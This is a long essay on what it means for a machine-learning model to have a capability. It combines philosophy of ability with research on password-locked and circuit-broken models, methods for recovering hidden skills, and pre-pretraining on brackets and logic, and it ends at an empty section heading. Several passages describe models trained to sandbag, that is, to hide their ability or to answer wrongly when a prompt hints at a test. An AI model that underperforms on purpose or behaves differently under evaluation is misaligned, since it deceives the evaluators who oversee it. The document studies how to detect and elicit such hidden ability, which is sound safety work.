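In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), David Lewis proposes a way to accept both "can" and "can't". He argues that to say someone can do something is to say that their doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts count. Lewis says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because his larynx and nervous system are compatible with speaking it and the ape's are not. But he also says that he can't speak Finnish, and so shouldn't be taken to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learned it.

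Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite this paper as a source of what philosophers call the orthodox account of ability. Applied to models, the account is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who work in machine learning already think this way.

Suppose L, P and N have the same architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and connections. Whether each "can" choose the right case endings then depends on what else we hold constant.

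| Facts held constant | L | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture | Can | Can | Can |
| The architecture, the starting parameters and a training budget that is enough for P but not for N | Can | Can | Cannot |
| The architecture and the parameters | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
| The architecture, the parameters and a prompt without the password | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

Every row is a legitimate use of "can". An evaluator who reports that P can't do the task and a critic who replies that it can may agree about all the facts but be using the word in the senses given by different rows. Lewis's account helps expose such false disagreements. It also explains how Locke's opponents went wrong. Their claim was true in one sense, and they treated it as true in another sense in which it would be interesting.

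An evaluator cannot tell from the account which row to use. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could hold more facts constant, such as that users won't know the password, until no model counted as able to do anything dangerous. Lewis complained of a similar trick among fatalists, who present irrelevant facts as relevant and conclude that people can do less than we suppose. The purpose of the evaluation has to determine which facts are relevant. If the worry is what someone could do with a stolen copy of the parameters, holding them constant would be a mistake, because the thief can train the model further. Holding the parameters constant is reasonable if only the developer can change them and users can only send prompts.

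### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin try to settle more of the question in advance, defining a capability by what a model would do if it "tried". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is *directed at* the task. It has the capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

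They also propose a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if she replaces 23 with 24, and the same answer if she replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model instructed to always output 57 fails the test, because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

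L without its password also fails the test, because its random answers vary even when only the wording changes. The evaluator discards those answers as cases of not trying. With the password, L changes the ending when she substitutes a noun from another class and keeps it the same when she rewords the sentence, so L is trying. It also succeeds, so it has the capability on this definition.

P is a harder case. Its answers are guesses, so she discards them all, which leaves nothing to count as a success or a failure. Taken literally, "if P tried, it would succeed" might count as true because P never tries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about models that try on only a narrow range of questions. For a related problem, they consider also requiring that a suitable action be practically available to the model. Whether an action is available depends on how likely the model is to produce outputs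 that would count as performing it. A definition with this requirement would exclude P.

Prompts that supply knowledge make the test harder to interpret. If the prompt explained the verbs and listed every noun's class, P's answers would depend on the noun and not the wording, as the test requires. But if the evaluator moves a noun to the wrong class in the list and P's ending changes to match, the better explanation is that P is looking the class up. Harding and Sharadin suggest the same kind of check for the model that outputs 57, changing the number in the instruction to see whether the answer changes with it. Such checks are a practical way to apply Greenblatt and colleagues' requirement that a reasonable prompt must not itself provide the capability.

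Their treatment of fine-tuning blocks Locke's slide completely. They identify a language model by its parameters and architecture alone. Everything else, including the prompt and the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities, is a background condition. On this view, fine-tuning produces a different model. P can't do the task even if a model made from P could, just as Vetter can't play the violin tonight even if she will play it in the future. The rule also applies to the random network, because deleting connections produces a different network too.

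The drawback is that L also becomes a different model once fine-tuning unlocks it, so its success is not direct evidence of what the original could do. Harding and Sharadin therefore add in a footnote that fine-tuning can be *indirect* evidence. If a model learns a task with very little computing compared with its original training, that suggests it could already do the task. They propose that the amount of fine-tuning required might measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

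P shows how this inference can fail. Suppose P read a hundred million sentences of its first language and then needs ten thousand sentences of the test language to reach 95%. Those ten thousand sentences amount to only 0.01% of its original training data, but they can easily contain the classes of a thousand nouns. The percentage is misleading because most of what P originally read was not about the task. It would be better to compare the new data with what the task requires.

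Harding and Sharadin also discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. They think this training usually leaves a harmful capability in place and makes the model less likely to try to use it. The training makes small changes, which further fine-tuning easily reverses and cleverly worded prompts get round. But they also imagine a case in which it works perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try. They are inclined to say that this model has lost the ability, although "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. They are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value. This case is the variant of L whose lock no prompt can open, and here they are inclined to side with Handfield and Bird.

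### What can the model reach on a budget?

Li and Liu don't ask whether a model has changed. They ask whether training has extended its accessible support, or what it can produce in practice on a given budget. They say explicitly that this depends on the starting model, the method of sampling, the signal that marks an answer as good and the amount of computing available. They distinguish four regimes:

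| Regime | The behaviour before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model produces it reliably with ordinary sampling | Make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but it turns up when the model answers many times | Make the rare successes common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It needs a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling rarely completes | Change how the model arrives at answers, with search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
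| Unsupported | Out of reach | Bring in new information, or change the model or the learning process |

Demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting occur within the accessible support. Barrier-crossing lies at its edge, and Li and Liu place unsupported behaviours outside it.

Their argument rests on a formula for a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the ideal result of this training is

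*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave to the response, *R* is the reward, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a smaller β shifts the probabilities further towards responses with higher rewards. Training multiplies each response's original probability by some factor, so a response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

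Suppose a leaky version of L gets a whole page of twenty endings right once in a thousand attempts. A perfect page earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. According to the formula, training with β at 0.5 raises the chance of a perfect page from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and training with β at 0.1 raises it to about 96%. Training has only made a rare behaviour common, though an observer who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned the language. As Li and Liu point out, an evaluator can check whether the behaviour was already present by sampling the original model many times.

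N has about one chance in a billion billion of producing a perfect page, and the formula with β at 0.1 raises that to roughly one in 50 trillion. A β of about 0.02 would in theory make a perfect page more likely than not, but in practice N would never produce one for the training to reward. This is why Li and Liu need a budget as well as a formula. The formula puts the boundary between elicitation and creation at exactly zero probability, where the mathematics breaks down. Even N's chance of a perfect page is above zero, so in practice the boundary depends on how long one can wait for a success.

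The running example also reveals a weakness in accessible support, which depends on what counts as one behaviour. If the reward goes to single endings instead of whole pages, N already gets each one right an eighth of the time, which is well within any sampling budget. With β at 0.1, the formula raises that eighth to over 99.9%. Somebody could go through all thousand nouns this way without ever rewarding an answer outside N's accessible support, yet N would end up with a list of noun classes that it did not have at the start. The test of reach would count this as eliciting the language, even though N had never seen a word of it before the training.

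Li and Liu could answer that they also count incorporating new information as creating a capability, and that the rewards for a thousand nouns are new information. That is the right verdict on N, but it now depends on what the rewards contained rather than on which answers N could reach. Accessible support has a similar difficulty with L. The password makes the language easy to elicit, but if it is a string of twelve random letters, there are about 95 million billion candidates, and no realistic search of prompts would find it. L's capability is therefore within accessible support for someone who knows the password and outside it for someone who doesn't, even though L is the same in both cases.

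### A difference of kind or of degree?

The strongest argument that L and P differ only in degree uses a series of models between them. Suppose P has learned the verbs of the test language but no noun classes. The next model has also learned the class of one noun, the next of two, and so on until the last has learned all thousand. Neighbouring models differ by three bits. It would be arbitrary to say that the 612th model is ready to learn the language and the 613th already has it. There are intermediate cases even for a single noun, since a model may have narrowed the noun's class to four of the eight and still have two bits to learn.

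The training methods form a continuum as well. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. L also needs information from outside, since somebody has to supply its password before it gives any right endings, and a password of twelve random lower-case letters contains about 56 bits. On this view, L needs 56 bits and P needs 3,000, and an evaluator should simply report those numbers.

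The case for a difference of kind starts from those same numbers. If the language had ten thousand nouns instead of one thousand, P would need 30,000 bits, and L would still need 56. The password stays the same length because it contains no information about the nouns. The information P needs grows with the task because it is the content of the task. Even if a very long password and a very small vocabulary took the same number of bits, they would be information about different things. On this argument, a capability is latent if the task-specific information was in the parameters before the test began, and new if the training supplied it.

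Broad's discussion of memory, in the same chapter as the steel ring, helps to explain why this matters. A reminder can bring back a man's memory of a town he visited last year, but the same reminder would have produced nothing if he had never gone. On the usual theory, which Broad sets out alongside its rivals, the visit left a trace that lasted until the reminder came. L's training on the language corresponds to the visit, its parameters hold the trace, and the password is the reminder. The same password has no effect on P, for which fine-tuning would correspond to the visit.

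The argument also explains why the random network seemed paradoxical. Its subnetwork had no trace of any photograph until Ramanujan and colleagues used photographs to choose it. Similarly, N stays within reach of its old answers when it is rewarded for single endings, but its information about the noun classes comes from the pattern of rewards. We can classify all of these cases correctly by asking where the information came from, whereas using levels, budgets or the identity of the model each leads to an unclear or wrong answer in at least one case.

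The series of intermediate models doesn't refute this. The 612th model already had the classes of some nouns before training and lacked the rest. A couple who buy a house partly with savings and partly with a loan are still using two different kinds of money, even though the proportions can vary by degrees. An evaluator of the 612th model would do best to report the proportions, and excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues propose, is one attempt to measure the part that training supplies.

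However, the example of noun classes favours this argument, because the classes are arbitrary and nobody could work them out. Many other skills involve answers that follow from known rules, such as the product of two twenty-digit numbers or the best move in a chess position. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets no information about the game beyond its rules, and may still go from hopeless to excellent. The rules determined the right moves from the start, but the program could not play well until it had done a great deal of computing. Such cases fit naturally into Li and Liu's barrier-crossing regime. In these cases, the difference between having a capability and being ready to acquire it does seem to be one of degree, measured by how much search or practice remains.

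P's verb rule falls in between. N can infer the rule from enough examples, so it partly lacks information and partly lacks the computation that would extract the rule. Breaking into computer systems is also a mixture, because it depends on facts about particular programs, which a model has either absorbed or not, and on the ability to reason through long chains of steps, which a model may have to any degree.

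## What does a capability look like when it is present but blocked?

An evaluator usually can't check whether a model has a skill that it never shows. To work around this, researchers take a model whose skill they have already measured, train it to hide the skill, and then try to recover it. Because they know the skill was in the parameters before the test began, they can attribute any failure to recover it to the recovery method.

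### Opening a password lock

The password for Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models was usually the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. The locked models typically had seven billion parameters and, without the password, imitated a weak model with one billion. Most of the prompts without the password contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would not unlock for just any added sentence. The locked tasks included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

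The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without the password. On the three tasks with written answers, four demonstrations worked almost as well as 512. MMLU may have needed more because its answers are single letters, which carry less information than full solutions and are easier to memorise. Weak demonstrations limited performance, however many there were. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their own level with the password.

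Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered in both after 512 demonstrations from only one of them. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less effective even before the demonstrations. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Locking also spread to a subject that the researchers had not locked, which was about as hard to unlock as the others.

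The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the locked model without demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, they had it write 640 solutions and trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked badly in mathematics when the model was locked into imitating the one-billion-parameter model, which solved so few problems that there was little to reward. It also failed when the model was locked into picking words at random.

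### Harder locks and other keys

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (changing a model's activations while it runs) as ways to recover hidden capabilities. They also made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that diverts the model's activations, in this case whenever the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, and steering failed.

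Later tests on the same kinds of locked model give a messier ranking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on two versions of a model called Mistral, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. These are their accuracies on multiple-choice questions, in per cent:

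| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-breaking, base | Circuit-breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
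| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

(Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Niyigaba and colleagues chose heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads when the model hid its ability.)

No method was best in all four columns. Fine-tuning did much worse on the password locks than a prompt with five examples, although it had seemed dependable on Greenblatt and colleagues' written tasks. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs on the base model. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both password-locked models.

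Le and colleagues argue that steering had failed because earlier researchers did it the wrong way. The usual method adds a fixed amount to the activations. Theirs first finds a direction *v* along which the activations differ between the locked and unlocked states, and then *sets* the activations' position along that direction:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* has length one, and *t* is the average position when the model answers honestly. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers moved the position from locked to unlocked, accuracy stayed at the locked level until about six-tenths of the way, near +31, and then jumped. Setting the position to zero therefore stopped short of that point, and on average it recovered only about a third of the hidden performance in that model.

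With the position set correctly at five layers, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with its password.) It recovered 99% and 94% in the two Mistral models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third model, Gemma. Because the edit is the same for every question, it can't determine which answer is right for each one. However, the researchers normally used the password to find the unlocked position. Without it, they recovered only about 28% on a test of dangerous knowledge.

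This method failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. Setting the position recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But the model scored within four percentage points of its original level when given the password, and removing the parameters that circuit-breaking had added restored the ordinary password lock. The researchers conclude that the capability was "gated, not destroyed".

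These results are in tension with the table, where fine-tuning the base model worked better against circuit-breaking than against the plain lock. The two teams used different models and training data, so neither result establishes how hard circuit-breaking is to remove. Measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. On Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model, Le and colleagues' method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%.

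### A thin layer over an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning often leaves the old computation in place and adds a small adjustment on top, which they call a wrapper. This is one explanation for why four examples, or one number at each of five layers, can bring back a whole skill.

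Their main experiment used small models that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned these models to count *b* instead. In many of the training strings, *b* occurred exactly one more time than *a*, so a model could take a shortcut by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning, the models that had seldom counted *b* beforehand did badly when asked to count *a*.

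Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons, the individual units of the network, restored the counting of *a* but damaged the counting of *b*. This is close to the clean removal that Tugby's test for internal obstacles requires. As with the random network that could classify photographs, the researchers used data to decide what to delete, so the choice of deletions may itself have supplied some of the ability. But choosing 15 neurons, even from a network of 10,000, takes only about 160 bits, which is not much information for building a counting procedure.

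Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity from a model's activations. In most cases, the probes could still recover the number of *a*'s at about the same layers as before fine-tuning. By their definition, a model has a capability if such a probe gives the right answer at some layer, even if the model's output is never right. A version of L might therefore still have the capability even if no prompt could elicit it.

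The evidence from retraining is weaker. Models that had often practised counting *b* before fine-tuning relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. When that practice had been rare, relearning took about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had first learned to count only *b*.

A more realistic experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained them to stop including plot twists, and one version of this training reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a comparison model that had never read a story with a twist. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the retrained model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. After 3,000 steps, the comparison model was slightly ahead, at 81% against 75%. The hidden skill gave the retrained model a head start,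 which an evaluator could easily miss by looking only at the end of training.

### How long does the hidden skill last?

Fine-tuning can wear away the underlying computation as well as add a wrapper over it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar that gave six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three of the six. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three. When given text that used the abandoned rules, however, they could still interpret it and use those rules to predict what came next. This ability declined only after many times more training, at about the same point as the models' internal representations of the rules began to change.

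Suppressing a behaviour and later eroding the underlying skill depend differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Suppression happens because the fine-tuning data push the output steadily in one direction, so after *t* steps at a learning rate η the parameters have moved a distance proportional to η*t*. Erosion comes from random variation between batches of data. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√*t*. With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes about ten times as long, but erosion takes about a hundred times as long. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore especially likely to hide a skill without removing it.

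The same thing happened with natural language. After training a model on English and French, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French within the first hundred steps, but the difference between its activations for normal and scrambled French sentences faded only later. If French returned to the training data before this difference faded, the model recovered it at once. Afterwards, it relearned French much more slowly. A model can thus start out like L and drift towards P, losing the skill but keeping some useful structure. In larger open models that write code, the researchers found a similar separation only in some cases.

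Fine-tuning can also add something new without disturbing what is already there. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves this for a simplified network, which learns a missing feature from less data than it would need if trained from scratch. P does the same when it keeps its verb rule and learns the noun classes. So even if the old computation is intact after fine-tuning, the model may still have learned something new.

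*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports gains of this kind in models that connect images with words. In one comparison, a score for semantic ability rose from 29.9 to 44.6 after fine-tuning. But the study defines acquisition as a rise in the score above its starting level, and unlocking an existing capability could also produce such a rise.

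### The signs of a blocked capability

When a capability is blocked, a narrow cue can bring back far more than the cue contains. Le and colleagues used grade-school science questions to find the direction for their edit, and the edit then released hidden answers about hazardous biology, which those questions do not contain. In the smallest models, a direction found on one subject recovered 98% of the hidden performance on another, compared with 99% on the same subject. Transfer between models that the researchers had locked separately was less complete, at 48% to 76%.

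Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes L and P on sentences that use only 100 of the thousand nouns, then tests them on all thousand equally often. If L's lock behaves like the real ones, its score on the other 900 nouns will rise too. P cannot infer the classes of those 900. Even if it learned every verb from the sentences, it would score about 21% overall, from full marks on 100 nouns and guesses on the rest. Improvement on untrained items is a much less reliable sign of a blocked capability when the skill follows a rule, because a model that has just learned the rule from a few examples can also apply it to new cases.

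Greenblatt and colleagues found an odder version of the same effect. On two of their four main tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the *weak* model's answers made it slightly more accurate. They regard this as a spurious side effect. But the weak model's answers are unlikely to have taught the extra skill, and a more natural explanation is that almost any further training can unlock the model a little.

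A second sign is that the model still does the relevant computation internally while its output is wrong, as it did when counting *a*. But a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the capability is absent, because a lock may take effect early, and circuit-breaking interferes with the activations every time the model runs.

Blocked capabilities also differ in what releases them, which depends more on how the skill was hidden than on the skill itself. Le and colleagues compared models that hid their abilities because of a prompt instruction with models fine-tuned to hide them. The directions separating the locked and unlocked states were almost at right angles in the two cases. A direction taken from the instructed models worked well on questions for other instructed models but recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in the fine-tuned ones. For P, by contrast, the subject matter is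 decisive.

If one method recovers none of a capability and a quite different method recovers nearly all of it, the capability is more likely to be blocked than absent.

### Would other locks open as easily?

Researchers built most of these locks to study them, and Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why natural ones may be harder to remove. A password lock can be a simple rule that switches between two behaviours, whereas in an ordinary model, whether a skill is hidden may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models were also trained on the strong behaviour as part of learning the lock, which may have made it easier to recover. In a forum post about the same experiments, Roger and Greenblatt add that other models might have to work out how to perform well without ever having trained on examples of it.

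Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection by building small models that learned the lock from the beginning, to see whether it mattered that the lock came late in training. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small. The lock also did not have to depend on a password. When a model did well on mathematics problems in English but badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation, a few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it.

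Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. They varied the wording of these hints so the models could not rely on one fixed phrase. Setting the activations' position recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance in three families of model. In another version, where the models wrote out their answers freely, the method failed on three of the four models for which the training had worked. The suppression was spread over many words, so there was no single point at which to undo it.

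Accidental blocks are better evidence, because nobody designs them to be easy to study. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems got worse at reasoning after further training. Forcing it to start reasoning did not fix this, because it often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. A stronger nudge recovered 41% of the extra loss after one kind of further training and only 6.5% after another. The researchers had decided in advance to call the skill suppressed if five training updates on how to reason closed three-quarters of the gap. They concluded that it was suppressed, and twenty updates closed 97% to 98% of the gap.

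This is one accidental block in one kind of model, and the training that removed it could also have taught the model something new. It does suggest that blocks can arise without anyone designing them and still be removed quickly. Models that actively resist elicitation could be harder to unlock than any of these, a caveat that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies to its own successes with training. For now, the evidence that a few examples are enough is strongest for blocks that researchers added late in training, on tasks where they could supply good answers.

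## Can training install a precondition without the capability?

To build a model like L, researchers take a model that has a skill and hide the skill. To build one like P, they train a model on something other than the task, check that it still can't do the task, and then measure how much less training it needs to learn the task. For comparison, they also need a model like N, with the same architecture but without the first round of training. Preconditions may also form unplanned in ordinary training, but they are easier to study when researchers install them deliberately.

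The cleanest experiments use pre-pretraining, which is training on artificial symbolic data before any natural language. The symbols have no meaning and the data contain no English, so whatever the model carries over can't be knowledge of English words.

### Brackets before English

Hu and colleagues compared several artificial languages, most of them made of brackets. In *k*-Dyck, *k* is the number of bracket types, and the last bracket opened must be the first to close, as in `([{}])`. *k*-Shuffle Dyck drops the nesting rule. Every bracket still has to close, but pairs may cross, so `([{])}` is valid even though the square bracket closes before the curly one opened inside it. To predict what can come next, a model must keep track of every open bracket, however long ago it opened. English also has dependencies between distant words. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb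 agrees with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet".

They expected a good first language to have a hierarchical structure, as English does, and to be one that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can learn in a way that carries over to longer strings. *k*-Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions, because a model can check a string by keeping a separate count for each type of bracket. *k*-Dyck is harder, since each closing bracket has to match one particular opening bracket.

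The main experiments used models with 160 million parameters. After the first round of training, every model trained on the same amount of English web text, about 665 million tokens over 10,000 steps.

| First training | Final loss on English | Steps of English that one step of it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| *k*-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Other English text | 3.754 | 6.65 |
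| Brackets of one type | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| None | 3.780 | – |
| Strings followed by a copy of themselves | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | −6.60 |

(These losses use natural logarithms, so they come out smaller than the same losses in bits. A negative number in the last column means that the first training set the model back.)

The random strings are the most important control. They gave the model the extra training steps with no structure to learn and did harm, so the benefit of brackets doesn't come from the extra training itself. The two conditions Hu and colleagues proposed fit the results only loosely, since *k*-Dyck fails the second but did better than brackets of one type, which meet both.

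In the row for English text, a step of English is worth 6.65 steps of English, which can't be because of what the text contains. Hu and colleagues note that this condition differs from training for longer because the learning rate warms up twice, once in each stage. Some of the apparent saving therefore seems to come from the two-stage schedule. The schedule isn't enough to produce a saving by itself, since the random strings went through it too and did harm. But *k*-Shuffle Dyck has only a small lead over English used in the same slot. It is still surprising that brackets prepared the model for English at least as well as real English did.

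Each of the helpful bracket languages had a best training duration, and training beyond it gave steadily worse results. *k*-Shuffle Dyck worked best at 500 steps, the shortest duration the researchers tried, and *k*-Dyck at 1,000.

The 33% saving comes from the larger experiment, which used a billion-parameter model. The unprepared model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English, and the prepared model reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total. Its bracket training used only about 30 million tokens, so each of those replaced roughly 17 tokens of English.

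Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model reused parts of what it had learned from brackets when processing English. After the bracket training, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the model on English and switched off the other half, replacing each head's output with its average. The model did better on English with only the bracket heads than with only the other half or with random selections of the same size. It was therefore processing English partly with heads it had organised for brackets. The full network did better still, so the bracket heads were not sufficient by themselves. Switching off the other heads hurt judgements about word forms more than judgements about syntax, which suggests that the bracket heads deal mainly with sentence structure. Yet bracket training had also improved the full model's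 judgements about word forms, which it could hardly have learned directly from brackets.

### Logic without the symbols

Cheng and colleagues separated the two stages more cleanly. They collected 247 rules of inference, such as inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", and wrote a program that chained them into derivations. Each training example gave the model the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and the model had to predict the next step. The program also made copies of each derivation with different letters so that the model could not rely on particular symbols.

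After about 2.6 billion tokens of this, they discarded the embeddings (a table that turns each symbol into a list of numbers) and the output head (which turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next symbol). They kept the 220 million parameters in between and attached untrained replacements for the discarded parts, sized for an English vocabulary of 32,768 tokens.

At this handover the model had no latent English ability for a prompt to draw out, because the numbers representing each English token were random, and so was the mapping from its activations back to words. Like an untrained model, it could do no better than guess evenly among the 32,768 tokens, which gives a loss of 15 bits per token.

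All the models then read about 100 billion tokens of English. Two of the four had learned other symbolic material first: one a mixture of the two bracket languages, the other a mixture of simple procedures (removing duplicates from a list, sorting it, and merging two lists). These are the final results, with the loss converted to bits:

| First training | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks | Loss on English, bits per token |
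|---|---|---|
| Logic | 87.4% | 3.469 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 3.469 |
| None | 77.3% | 3.483 |
| Simple procedures | 76.8% | 3.471 |

The models trained first on logic and on brackets reached the same loss, but their task scores differed by seven points. Two kinds of first training can therefore prepare a model equally well for predicting text but differ in how well they prepare it for particular skills. An evaluator who tracked only the loss would have seen almost no difference among the four models.

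The logic-trained model's advantage over the other models was clearest on word forms, reading comprehension, and tasks that combine two operations. The tasks on word forms ask for the plural of "child", for example, or the *-ing* form of "run". No logical derivation contains these answers, so the first training seems to have made it easier to learn facts that it did not include. P's verb rule does not make the noun classes easier to learn. On some other tasks, such as copying a string, the logic-trained model may have been more like L than P. A model that has learned to carry formulas from one line of a derivation to the next can presumably copy, so perhaps it had the skill at the handover and lacked only a connection to English letters.

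The size of the advantage is much less certain than its existence. Cheng and colleagues started with 130 tasks and kept those on which at least one of the *pre-pretrained* models reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the unprepared model had mastered. Of the 17 tasks left, two have six questions each and one has a single question, which can move the average by almost six points if all tasks count equally. The result for word forms is more reliable because it rests on 344 questions, and logic led there by at least 5.5 points. Each condition also had only one full training run. The researchers repeated the first 10 billion tokens with other random starting values, but used those runs to compare the models' internal structure and not their scores.

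The headline figure is 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens, but the unprepared model finished at 77.3%, so it must have reached 80% at an earlier checkpoint and then declined. When an average fluctuates like this, exactly when it crosses a threshold is partly luck.

The unprepared model also trained on about 2.5 billion fewer tokens than the others, but this probably doesn't explain the benefit of logic training. Subtracting the logic tokens still leaves a saving of about 33 billion, and the model that learned simple procedures had just as much extra training but ended half a point below the unprepared one. Example length is a bigger concern when comparing the three symbolic conditions. The logic examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long and the others only 128, so part of the advantage of logic may come from practice with long inputs.

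### Preparation for one task can hinder another

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that far less preparation could greatly reduce the amount of ordinary data a model needs. They also replaced the token embeddings before moving on to ordinary data. After 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, only 0.3% of the amount of English that followed, a model needed only 55% as much English text as an unprepared model to reach the same loss. The figure was 67% for computer code and, after 10.4 million procedural tokens, 86% for school-style mathematics problems. The reductions were smaller for models with 1.3 billion parameters, which needed 66% as much English and 75% as much code.

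The gains in code carried over to a test of writing short programs. A small prepared model solved some of the problems, whereas the same model without preparation solved none in 80 attempts at each. In Li and Liu's terms, the first training, which contained no code, helped bring some solutions within a budget of 80 samples.

Their most informative experiments used tiny networks with two layers, which learned an artificial procedure and then one of several test tasks. In the retrieval task, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values and must give the value that belongs to one marker. In reversed addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so that it can carry digits in the order in which it writes them. These are the average accuracies over ten runs, in per cent:

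| First training | Retrieval | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets of four types | 98.3 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| A cellular automaton | 10.5 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 44.6 | 93.5 |

(A cellular automaton is a row of zeros and ones that a fixed rule turns into the next row, over and over.)

Each of these procedures was the best preparation for one task and worse than no preparation on at least one other. Training on nested brackets first took retrieval from near failure to near perfection but more than halved accuracy on reversed addition. Results for reversed addition varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for the unprepared networks, but a drop of 40 points is hard to attribute to that variation alone. This supports the earlier point that a precondition only makes sense relative to a task. The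 network that learned brackets first was like P for retrieval but started behind N for reversed addition.

Latent preconditions, like latent capabilities, can apparently be masked, so that the preparation is present but blocked. Some of the networks first learned to copy a sequence and then trained on retrieval, where they reached only 18.8% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept only the attention layers from the first training. They reset the rest to random values. These were the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Accuracy rose to 99.0%. The attention layers had contained excellent preparation for retrieval, but what the MLP layers had learned about copying interfered with it. An evaluator who trained only the complete network would have concluded that copying was little use as preparation.

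### Habits that make rewards possible

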